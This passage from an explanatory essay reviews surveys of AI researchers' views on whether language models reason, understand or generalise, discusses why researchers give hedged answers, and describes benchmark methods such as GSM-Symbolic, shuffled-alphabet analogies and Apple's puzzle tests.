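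The demand for explanations is less clear. A language model can give an explanation for any answer, even for "sugar cube" in the coffee-bean riddle, so it easily meets the condition if any explanation will do. If the explanation has to describe how the system really reached its answer, someone has to look inside the model to check. The chapter does not report whether respondents thought that language models met any of these conditions.

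Their answers to a question about symbolic AI, meaning systems that apply explicit rules and logic, are an indirect sign of their opinion. Asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% estimated at least half. It is unclear what half would mean, since there is no standard way to count techniques, but those who gave this answer probably doubted that a neural network could reach human-level reasoning alone. OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, which Bubeck says needed no proof checker, is some evidence that their estimates were too high, at least for mathematics.

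Many researchers also distrust the tests. In Højer and colleagues' survey, 62% believed that no adequate test of intelligence exists. Tests of generalisation were the most popular existing option, accepted by 37%. In AAAI's survey, 75% agreed with a different statement, that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research. Researchers who distrust the tests have little reason to change their opinions when scores improve.

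### Understanding in 2022 and 2025

An earlier survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), shows how divided researchers were before ChatGPT came out. The survey ran in May and June 2022 and covered natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. It reports the answers of 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

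Among respondents who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". When the model also had access to images or other kinds of data, 67% agreed. Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use it as they thought the field should. Some commented that they would have preferred a definition, but only 3–5% marked the question as ill-posed.

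The even split may partly reflect who took part. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. If Americans had made up 35% of respondents, and everyone else had answered like the non-Americans who took part, agreement would have been around 45%. Men were also more likely to agree than women (58% compared with 37%).

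Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Their average guess for the statement about understanding was 49%, which was almost exactly right. But they greatly overestimated support for scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, while the average guess was 47%. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion about large models didn't reflect what most of the field thought.

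Højer and colleagues compare this survey with their own, which listed language understanding as an extra criterion without defining it. In their survey, 36% of respondents said current systems lacked it. In 2022, 49% had denied that a text-only model could understand language, and Højer and colleagues conclude that opinion has changed since then.

The two results are only loosely comparable. In 2022 the question was whether some model could ever understand language, and in 2025 it was whether existing systems lack this ability. The second survey also covered many more fields, and the boxes its respondents left empty are hard to interpret. By late 2024 ChatGPT could also process images as well as text, so a closer comparison is with the 2022 statement about models trained on several kinds of data, which 33% rejected. By that measure, scepticism didn't fall between 2022 and 2025.

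### Whether scaling will be enough

The press picked up the AAAI survey's result on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The article presents this as a judgment about language models, but the survey's wording covered current AI approaches in general. The article also gives the total as all 475 respondents, but fewer may have answered this question, since only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI.

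A respondent could doubt that scaling will lead to AGI and still think that current models reason. For instance, they might think that models reason well about mathematics but will never learn on the job as a new employee does. So the 76% isn't a count of researchers who think that language models don't reason, though people sometimes use it that way.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a member of the panel, gave Live Science a reason for doubt that does concern how the models work. He argued that current methods train large circuits, which represent concepts so inefficiently that they have to be enormous, act "essentially as a glorified lookup table", and still leave gaps. As evidence, he said that ordinary human players can beat supposedly superhuman programs at the board game Go. His argument resembles Block's about the machine with stored conversations, except that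 Russell expects the gaps to show in the machine's behaviour, so tests should be able to find them if he is right.

The same article reports that some respondents thought progress was stalling, and mentions that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 later in 2025.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed mostly experts who believe that scaling language models will be enough to reach AGI, according to its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*. AISI wanted to learn what stood in the way in the relatively near future, and it warns readers not to take the results as the full range of expert opinion. The underlying study, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, combined the interviews with a literature review and an internal workshop, and describes AI as of September 2025.

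Even these experts thought much was missing. Most agreed that the systems' failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming. Agents asked to write scientific papers had mostly produced recycled ideas or uninteresting hypotheses. Some interviewees thought AGI would be impossible unless models could keep learning after release. The institute's summary also lists trouble with tasks whose results are hard to check, tasks that take a person more than a few hours, and messy environments. In one trial, a Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine didn't make a profit.

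That summary has no heading called "reasoning" or "planning". The institute says AI systems perform at expert level where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding. It treats how far this performance generalises as the harder question. It discusses planning only in a looser sense, as the ability to stay on track over days of work and correct mistakes along the way. So these experts, at least as the institute summarises them, had mostly stopped asking whether the models can reason at all.

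### What experts expect their colleagues to think

A larger group has made forecasts that mention reasoning and generalisation. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a carefully chosen panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. In the second wave, in August and September 2025, 277 of them answered. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), they included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

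The institute gave them a list of possible weaknesses of AI. For each one, they predicted what percentage of the panel's experts will agree at the end of 2030 that it is a serious cognitive limitation of the best systems. To make the list, the institute had asked panellists to name limitations in their own words and then picked the most common answers, as it explained in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. Planning isn't on the list, so either few panellists named it or the institute counted it under something else.

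The median prediction was 30% for shallow reasoning and 50% for limited ability to generalise. Only metacognition, which here includes knowing what one doesn't know and continuing to learn, had a median above 50%, at 55%. The other medians were 50% for embodiment, 35% for hallucination, 30% for collaboration between systems and 20% for long-term memory. When members of the public answered the same question, their medians for all the items were between 25% and 35%.

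The experts disagreed widely. The middle half of their predictions ran from 20% to 57% for reasoning and from 25% to 60% for generalisation. These ranges overlap almost entirely, and despite the difference between the medians, many experts expected reasoning to be the more persistent problem, or expected both to persist.

In their written comments, respondents who predicted a low figure for reasoning pointed to the past year's progress in agents and reasoning models, and expected more from longer computation and tool use. Those who predicted a high figure often granted that AI would become superhuman in closed, formal areas such as mathematics and code, but they doubted that it could reason informally about "the messy open world" without a new kind of architecture. On generalisation, optimists expected help from synthetic data and from learning while the model is in use, whereas pessimists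 thought the weakness was built into the architecture.

These numbers are forecasts of other people's opinions. A median of 30% doesn't mean that the experts saw a 30% chance of models being unable to reason in 2030, or that 30% of them thought models couldn't reason in 2025. A panellist who is certain that models will reason well by 2030 could still answer 30% because she expects 30% of her colleagues to remain unconvinced. A panellist who answers 50% may expect an even split, or may have no idea which view most experts will hold.

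One forecaster reasoned this way in a comment, predicting that failures on truly novel tasks would still be considered a serious barrier, "especially by economists and policymakers". Economists and think-tank staff made up 57% of the experts in this wave, so if the panel's membership stays similar, the answer in 2030 will depend heavily on people who don't build or study the models.

When Michael and colleagues' survey asked researchers to guess what their colleagues thought at the time, they missed by about 20 percentage points on average, partly because they had to choose between five broad ranges. Those who were completely confident did slightly worse than those who were only slightly confident. Taking the median cancels out some individual errors, but the guesses about scaling show that a whole field can be wrong in the same direction. Forecasts of opinion five years ahead should be even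 less reliable than these guesses about current opinion.

Later waves covered other subjects. Wave 4, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, dealt with AI research and the companies that do it. Wave 9, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, dealt with catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Wave 8, in April and May 2026, came closest to the earlier questions because it was about AGI. But its published highlights, in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), don't cover the earlier list of limitations.

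In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. Assuming that the panel will agree, the median expert expected it to do so by 2050. These forecasts seem more optimistic than AAAI's 76% but don't contradict it, because an expert can think that scaling current methods will fail and that someone will find better methods by 2050.

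### How old the answers are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, published in February 2026, includes a table of things that "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do. The list of things AI cannot do includes solving problems that need novel insight or "heavy compositional reasoning" (reasoning that combines many parts), carrying out projects lasting several days without help, writing text with very high reliability and no false statements, doing household work with a robot, and performing equally well in languages with little presence online.

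This is a summary of expert opinion, not a poll. It doesn't give the number of experts who agreed or the question they answered, so we can't compare its "most" with Højer and colleagues' 59%. The wording also combines two claims, one of which could be true without the other. A model might find a new idea for a short proof but fail at a long combination of familiar steps, or the reverse.

Like AISI's interviewees a few months earlier, Bengio and colleagues said that AI lacked original insight. That is no longer true in mathematics, but it may still be true in the experimental sciences, because a laboratory can't check a hypothesis as quickly as a computer can check a proof. Since the experts' view of mathematics was out of date within a year, answers from the winter of 2024–25 may not describe today's models. OpenAI's o1 was only months old when Højer and colleagues ran their survey, and many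 respondents may have been thinking of models that wrote a chain of thought only when prompted.

Researchers haven't necessarily changed their minds as the models have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and skilled forecasters who took part in both the first wave of its survey, in summer 2025, and the eighth, which ended on 11 May 2026. They estimated how much AI will affect society by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 8 is a technology as important as electricity. Over nine months of rapid progress, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of participants changed their answer by one point or less. However, these questions were about social impact rather than reasoning, and the results can't show whether anyone has changed their mind since the eighth wave.

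The table lists the surveys, the interviews and the summary of expert opinion by date. Its last column shows which came before the models of 2026.

| Date | Whose opinions | Question | Main result | Before the models of 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | 327 NLP researchers (Michael and colleagues) | Could some text-only model understand language? | 51% agreed | Yes |
| November 2024–January 2025 | 303 researchers, mostly academics (Højer and colleagues) | Which criteria of intelligence do current systems lack? | Reasoning 59%, planning 58%, generalisation 54% | Yes |
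| November 2024–January 2025 | The same 303 researchers | Are current systems intelligent? | About 29% agreed | Yes |
| Published March 2025 | Up to 475 members of the AI research community (AAAI) | Will scaling current approaches achieve AGI? | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely | Yes |
| August–September 2025 | 277 experts (LEAP) | What share of the panel will call each item a serious limitation in 2030? | Median of 30% for reasoning and 50% for generalisation | Yes, but the forecast is for 2030 |
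| October 2025 | Experts who mostly expect scaling to be enough (AISI) | What stands between current systems and AGI? | Most named a lack of original insight | Yes |
| February 2026 | "Most experts", without a count (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | What can AI not do? | Multi-day projects and problems that need novel insight, among other things | Yes, nearly all of them |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP's experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists? | Median probability of 80% | Only those from later in the year |

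## Why many researchers give hedged answers

A hedged answer avoids a plain yes or no. Someone may say "it depends", agree only weakly, or object that the question has no clear meaning. Surveys differ in how they treat these replies, and if a questionnaire does not allow them, researchers can look more decided than they are.

### What hedges look like in the surveys

Michael and colleagues offered four main answers: "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". They told respondents to choose a weak answer if they leaned even slightly to one side, and gave "depends, leaning negative" as an example. The 51% who agreed that a text-only model could understand language therefore include respondents whose real answer was "depends, leaning positive". On some questions, most of the agreement was weak. For instance, 30% expected funding and jobs in their field to fall by at least half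 within ten years, but only 7% chose "agree".

Hedges are harder to identify in the answers that Højer and colleagues collected. When asked whether current systems are intelligent, about two thirds of respondents chose "agree" or "disagree" rather than "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". But someone who is quite sure that the systems aren't intelligent might still choose "disagree", because "strongly" can suggest strong feelings as well as certainty. Michael and colleagues used a scale on which "disagree" was the firmest negative answer.

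Michael and colleagues also let respondents say that they were insufficiently informed, that the question was ill-posed or that they preferred not to answer. "Ill-posed" meant that they rejected the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, or thought the statement had no coherent interpretation. Only 3–5% chose this answer on the questions about language understanding. The three answers together made up less than 20% of responses on every question, and less than 10% on three quarters of them. The most common was "insufficiently informed", which many people chose when asked about future funding or about whether particular lines of research were on the wrong track.

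The published percentages exclude respondents who didn't take a side. If 51% of the rest agreed about text-only models, then between 41% and just under 50% of all respondents agreed.

Some respondents to Højer and colleagues' survey hedged in their own words. One wrote that more "unsure" or "it depends" options could have helped. Another objected to yes-or-no questions, saying that no threshold separates the intelligent from the unintelligent. A third found the idea of ranking people by intelligence abhorrent. The form required at least one criterion, so this person chose some "under duress", and the published results count those choices like any others.

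Besides the 303 people who completed Højer and colleagues' survey, 86 started it and gave up, many of them right after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suggest that even researchers interested in intelligence find it hard to say what they mean by it. That may be why some gave up, but people also abandon online surveys because they are busy or only wanted to see the questions. Of the 303 who finished, all but three said whether current systems are intelligent, and all but five answered the question about what the systems lack.

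Forecasters can hedge by giving a wide range. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts when AGI would arrive, assuming that it comes before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% probability that it would arrive by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065. These dates are 26 years apart, and there is still a 50% chance that AGI arrives before the first or after the second.

### How the answer options change the result

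Suppose we ask 100 researchers whether language models reason. Thirty firmly believe the models do, 30 firmly believe they don't, and 40 think it depends. Of those 40, 16 lean towards yes and 24 towards no. The table shows what different surveys of the same people would find.

| Answer options | Answers | Apparent share who think that models reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 46 yes, 54 no | 46% |
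| "Yes", "no" or "it depends" | 30 yes, 30 no, 40 "it depends" | 30% |
| The same, counting only those who took a side | 30 yes, 30 no | 50% |
| A box to tick if models lack reasoning | 42 ticked, 58 not ticked | 58%, if the reader is careless |

For the last row, I assume only that everyone who firmly says no ticks the box, along with half of those who lean towards no. The 58 people who leave it empty then include 12 who lean towards no, so counting them all as believers is a mistake. With a forced choice, we can't tell that 40 people are hedging. If we add "it depends" as an option, we can count those 40 but no longer see which way they lean.

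Michael and colleagues left out a middle option on purpose, "to push respondents to consider where they actually stand". This stops people from choosing the middle to save effort, but it also makes a slight preference look like an opinion. Højer and colleagues offered "unsure" on one question, about whether other researchers in the respondent's field share the respondent's notion of intelligence, and roughly 35% chose it. People are probably less sure of their colleagues' opinions than of their own, so we can't assume that 35% would be unsure whether models reason.

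Even the range of options can influence the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on an internet forum, criticises a question about three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slowest scenario, AI can already do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents had no option for less progress, which the post argues could have raised their expectations. One of the survey report's authors replied that the question asked for the best match, so people who expected less could still choose the slow scenario. The author also said that some panellists thought this scenario had already come true.

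To measure such an effect, researchers have to give different versions of a question to different people. The post cites a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. In another survey, by the research group AI Impacts, the median date for human-level AI shifted by 69 years when the question referred to "occupations" instead of "tasks". The two words don't mean quite the same thing, and people are bad at estimating tiny probabilities, so we shouldn't expect effects this large on a question about reasoning, though nobody seems to have measured them.

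### What an unticked box means

When Højer and colleagues asked what current systems lack, 47% of respondents left the box for embodiment empty, although ChatGPT has no body. An empty box therefore doesn't show that a respondent thinks the models have that trait.

Højer and colleagues infer that researchers hesitate to say what the systems cannot do, mainly because most criteria had more ticks for "relevant" than for "lacking". But this comparison depends heavily on how many people consider a criterion relevant. For reasoning, 83% did, so "lacking" would have had more ticks only if more than 83% had denied that models reason. Across all the criteria, including three extra ones that the survey left undefined, "lacking" had more ticks only for embodiment and consciousness, the two that the fewest people considered relevant (23% and 35%).

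The result for embodiment doesn't carry over to the other criteria, although it looks like better evidence of hesitation. Suppose all the respondents knew that ChatGPT has no body, so that 53% of those who believed the systems lacked embodiment ticked that box. If people who doubted that models reason had ticked reasoning at the same rate, the 59% who ticked it would imply that 111% of respondents doubted that models reason, which is impossible. So respondents must have been readier to tick reasoning than embodiment, and at least part of the 47% who didn't tick embodiment must be due to a cause specific to that criterion.

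People may have skipped embodiment because they didn't regard it as a criterion of intelligence. This can't be true of everyone, since at least 30% of respondents said that the systems lacked embodiment without calling it relevant. Others may have been thinking of robots that run on language models, or may have counted a data centre as a physical environment.

The answers about consciousness also count against the idea of a general reluctance. Of the respondents, 63% said that the systems lack it, more than for any other criterion. There is no accepted test for consciousness, so cautious respondents should have been especially slow to say this. Some may well have hesitated, but we can't tell how many from the survey, which would have needed to offer "has it", "lacks it" and "unsure" for each criterion.

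### Possible causes

Some researchers hedge because abilities come in degrees. This cause has the most direct evidence because respondents gave it themselves. Several told Højer and colleagues that intelligence is a spectrum and that a yes-or-no question distorts it. The same applies to reasoning. We have to choose a threshold before saying whether a model can reason, just as we do before saying whether a system that gets most 40-digit sums wrong can add. However, only 35 respondents described extra criteria and 33 left general comments, so we don't know how common this reason is.

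Respondents also complained about ambiguous words. When Michael and colleagues asked whether it is inherently unethical to build systems that predict people's psychological characteristics, 48% agreed that it is, and some respondents commented that their answer depended on the characteristic or on the information the system would use. If ambiguity causes hedging, experts should find it easier to agree about concrete tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that most experts agree that AI can hold fluent conversations in many languages, debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks and solve graduate-level science problems of the kind set in exams. This fits, but it is weak evidence, because a list of points of agreement leaves out the contested ones. A better test would be to give half the respondents a definition of reasoning and see whether they hedge less.

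Questions about "language models" also often don't specify the system, which could be a small model on a laptop or the newest reasoning model with a scaffold. Michael and colleagues' respondents were more likely to say that a model could understand language if it had access to images or other data as well as text. This shows that researchers' answers depend on the system. They may hedge when a question doesn't specify one, but that is a conjecture.

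Researchers may also hedge because most evidence concerns what models do, while many of them care about how models do it. In Michael and colleagues' survey, only 36% of respondents agreed that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Yet 51% thought that a text-only model could understand language, so some must have believed that a model could do so even though such tests couldn't measure how well it did. Those respondents could reasonably hedge however high the scores were, though the survey doesn't show whether they did.

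Researchers may also hedge because they can't keep up with new models. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, which runs the test, added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. An expert's knowledge could go out of date while the survey was still open. But people with outdated knowledge can be confidently wrong instead of cautious, and Højer and colleagues didn't ask their respondents which models they had used.

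The explanation with the least evidence is that researchers are reluctant to be proved wrong. Højer and colleagues mention an unwillingness to commit as one possible reason why fewer people strongly disagreed when asked about future systems. The share of people who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed fell from 34% for current systems to 23% for future ones. But the future is harder to know, so even people who didn't fear embarrassment should have answered less strongly. Both this survey and Michael and colleagues' were anonymous, which removes much of the reason to fear embarrassment. LEAP awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules meant to reward honest forecasts. Reluctance may matter more in interviews and on social media, where researchers speak under their own names.

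### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within them

A group's answers can be spread out because its members are unsure or because they are confident and disagree. If 50 people are certain that something will happen and 50 are certain that it won't, the average probability is 50%. It is also 50% if all 100 have no idea.

Murphy and colleagues separated the two in LEAP's forecasts. On many questions, each panellist gave a median and a lower and upper figure, with a 25% chance that the outcome would fall below the lower one and a 25% chance that it would exceed the upper one. The team fitted a probability distribution to each panellist's figures and pooled the distributions. If expert *i*'s distribution has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the variance of the pooled distribution is

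Var(X) = E[σᵢ²] + Var(μᵢ).

Here E[σᵢ²] is the average uncertainty within each expert, and Var(μᵢ) is the disagreement between them. Suppose one expert predicts 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance within experts is 25 and the variance between them is 100, so the experts' own uncertainty accounts for a fifth of the total variance. If each had a standard deviation of 10 points, uncertainty and disagreement would contribute equally.

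The experts' real forecasts were close to this even split. Across all the questions that let them express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within each expert and 51% from disagreement between experts. For members of the public, only 37% came from uncertainty within each person.

In one question, experts forecast the share of US working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The middle half of their median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. Each expert also gave a lower and an upper figure, and the medians of these were 9% and 28%, so a typical expert's uncertainty was about as wide as the spread between experts. Experts' own uncertainty made up 65% of the variation for 2025 and 53% for 2030, so disagreement between them mattered more for the later date.

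The experts' professions don't seem to explain why they disagreed. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy specialists, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 5%.

The even split may not hold for opinions about reasoning. LEAP asked its panellists what share of the panel will consider shallow reasoning or limited generalisation a serious limitation in 2030, and each gave a single number. Their answers varied widely, so we know that they disagreed, but we can't tell how sure each of them was.

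Such a number can be mistaken for a hedge. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists will say in 2030 that the rapid-progress scenario fits best, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. According to the forum post, a person who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as a person who is 99% sure of it. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025.

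### When a hedge is the most accurate answer

"It depends" is accurate when the answer varies and the speaker says what it varies with. For example, "It can add 20-digit numbers but not 40-digit ones" describes the adding system better than yes or no. "I don't know" is also accurate when the evidence fits both answers. For example, the system could have got its scores with or without learning the general rule for carrying.

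A probability can also be a good hedge, because other people can check it. In 2025 the median expert on LEAP gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. A mathematician working with Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, as Williams reported. A single event can't show that 20% was unreasonable, since things with a 20% chance happen one time in five, but we can still score the forecast. Under the squared-error rule, where lower is better, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 when the event happens and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Over many questions, such scores show whose caution was justified. We can't score an answer of "it depends" in this way unless the speaker says what it depends on.

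A hedged answer hides a researcher's view if they have a clear expectation about the cases that matter. Michael and colleagues suspect that some answers to their survey partly signalled which camp a respondent identified with, and researchers may likewise say "it depends" to distance themselves from both enthusiasts and sceptics. One way to check whether a hedge hides a view is to name a model and a type of problem it hasn't seen, then ask how likely the model is to get at least nine out of ten right. A researcher who answers "95%" was probably hedging about the word "reasoning", while one who answers "50%" is unsure what the model can do.

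## How reasoning is tested

To test a model on problems it hasn't seen, researchers need problems it can't solve from memory. They commonly get these by changing details that shouldn't matter in a familiar problem, changing the rules so that a memorised answer is wrong, making a puzzle harder step by step, or posing a problem that nobody has solved.

### School mathematics with the details changed

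Like Mitchell's student with the memorised textbook solution, a model that relies on memory should do worse when the details of a problem change. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, call this a robustness problem, because the model seems to do well but becomes unreliable after minor changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes between changing a problem's numbers, which tests whether a model is reciting its training data, and adding irrelevant information, which tests whether it is matching the question to a familiar pattern.

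In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used both versions. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 variants from each template. They tested 25 models, most of them small models that anyone can download.

Most models did worse on the variants than on the originals. Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to 79%, for example, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed (95.0% and 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers also made some questions longer by adding conditions, such as a further price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills in a question about the price of a phone call. With two such additions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 82% to 45% and GPT-4o from 95% to 88%, but OpenAI's o1-preview scored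 94%, about the same as without them.

Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores the most. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell from 93% on the ordinary variants to 77% on questions with such remarks for o1-preview, from 95% to 63% for GPT-4o, and from 81% to 18% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

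Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models probably match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. They would expect a pupil who understands the mathematics to do just as well when the names change, but they didn't test any pupils. How pupils would handle the irrelevant detail about small kiwis is even less clear, because school problems rarely include a number that isn't needed.

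The evidence from the changed names and numbers is also weaker than it looks. A model with a true accuracy of 80% can easily score 76% or 84% on 100 questions by luck. Fifty variants of one question also provide less evidence than 50 separate questions, because a model that does badly on one variant will probably do badly on the others. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for this, and found a significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained four of the eight changes. In five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompts, two of which asked for a short program instead of a written solution.

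A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real. Długosz and colleagues didn't retest OpenAI's models or the longer questions, and they didn't retest the irrelevant remarks, which had by far the largest effect. There seem to be no published GSM-Symbolic scores for the leading models of 2026, so we don't know whether irrelevant remarks mislead them as they misled the best models of 2024.

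### Alphabets in a new order

Researchers can test whether a model is relying on memory by changing a task's rules so that the memorised answer is wrong. In ordinary arithmetic, 7 + 5 is 12. In base 9, where the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens, the answer is 13. A model that has only memorised sums will still answer 12, while one that has learned how carrying works can adapt. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied this method to arithmetic, programming, drawing and other tasks. GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but worse than on the familiar ones. This suggests that they had some general skill but also relied on habits that worked only under the usual rules.

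In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) did the same with letter puzzles. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell then showed people and models alphabets with two to 20 letters out of order. In an alphabet where "e" and "m" have swapped places, the letter after "d" is "m". They also used two alphabets made of symbols.

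Across all the alphabets, people got 75% of the puzzles right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with the shuffled alphabets as with the normal one, but the models did worse, and worse still with symbols. GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter in the new alphabets, so the models hadn't simply misunderstood them.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who had earlier claimed that GPT-3 could reason by analogy, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that models can generalise to such puzzles. They suggested that the models' errors came from difficulty with counting, which is needed to find a letter's place in an unfamiliar alphabet. In the published version, Webb et al. (2025) report that a newer version of GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code. *Evaluating the Robustness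 of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the puzzles were meant to test general mechanisms of analogy, whereas counting letter positions is a method specific to the alphabet.

Trouble with counting could plausibly explain failures on puzzles that involve sorting letters or skipping every other one. It is a less convincing explanation when the answer is just the next letter, which GPT-4 could find without code. But the reply shows that a low score can come from weakness in a skill the researchers didn't mean to test.

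Long, Xu and Parhi gave the puzzles to five newer models in November 2026 (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, 2026). They used one shuffled alphabet and 1,200 puzzles, half with neighbouring letters and half with letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
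| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

In an earlier experiment, people scored 51.5% on the puzzles with letters two places apart. Four of the five models did better, and GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, made hardly any mistakes. The 2024 result is therefore out of date for the best models, but not for all models. GLM-5.3 got only 7% right when repairing a sequence of letters two places apart.

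Long and colleagues took their puzzles from the benchmark that Webb and colleagues used, so the newer models' training data may have included that shuffled alphabet or many similar puzzles. Another shuffled alphabet would be a better test and would be easy to make, since 26 letters have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also score well by using a method the researchers didn't intend. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested reasoning models on visual analogy puzzles, in which a few example pictures change in the same way and the solver must change a new picture to match. The models did very well but, as Quanta Magazine reports, they often relied on "surface-level 'shortcuts'". The researchers could see this because they had asked the models to state the rule in words as well as give the answer.

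Suppose the intended rule is "remove the top shape", and the top shape is red in every picture. The rule "remove the red shape" then gives the same answers, so marking only the answers can't show which rule a model used unless some picture has a blue shape on top. The rule that a model writes down may not be the one it used, but puzzles that the wrong rule can solve are a poor test of the right one either way. The score is then weaker evidence of how the model would do on new puzzles than it seems.

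### Apple's puzzles

Farajtabar and his colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* because they could make a puzzle harder without changing its rules. They didn't trust the usual mathematics benchmarks. People did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models did worse, possibly because they had trained on the older questions.

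They used four puzzles, and a simulator checked every move.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a piece of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent without their own agent there.
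- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time.

The team compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, with similar models that don't. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ways and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1.

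On the easiest puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds of model failed completely, though the reasoning models could handle somewhat larger puzzles before their accuracy fell to about zero.

As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. More surprisingly, they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most had plenty of tokens left. This effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The researchers also examined the solutions Claude tried in its chains of thought. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. It found the right solution late on medium puzzles and never found it on hard ones.

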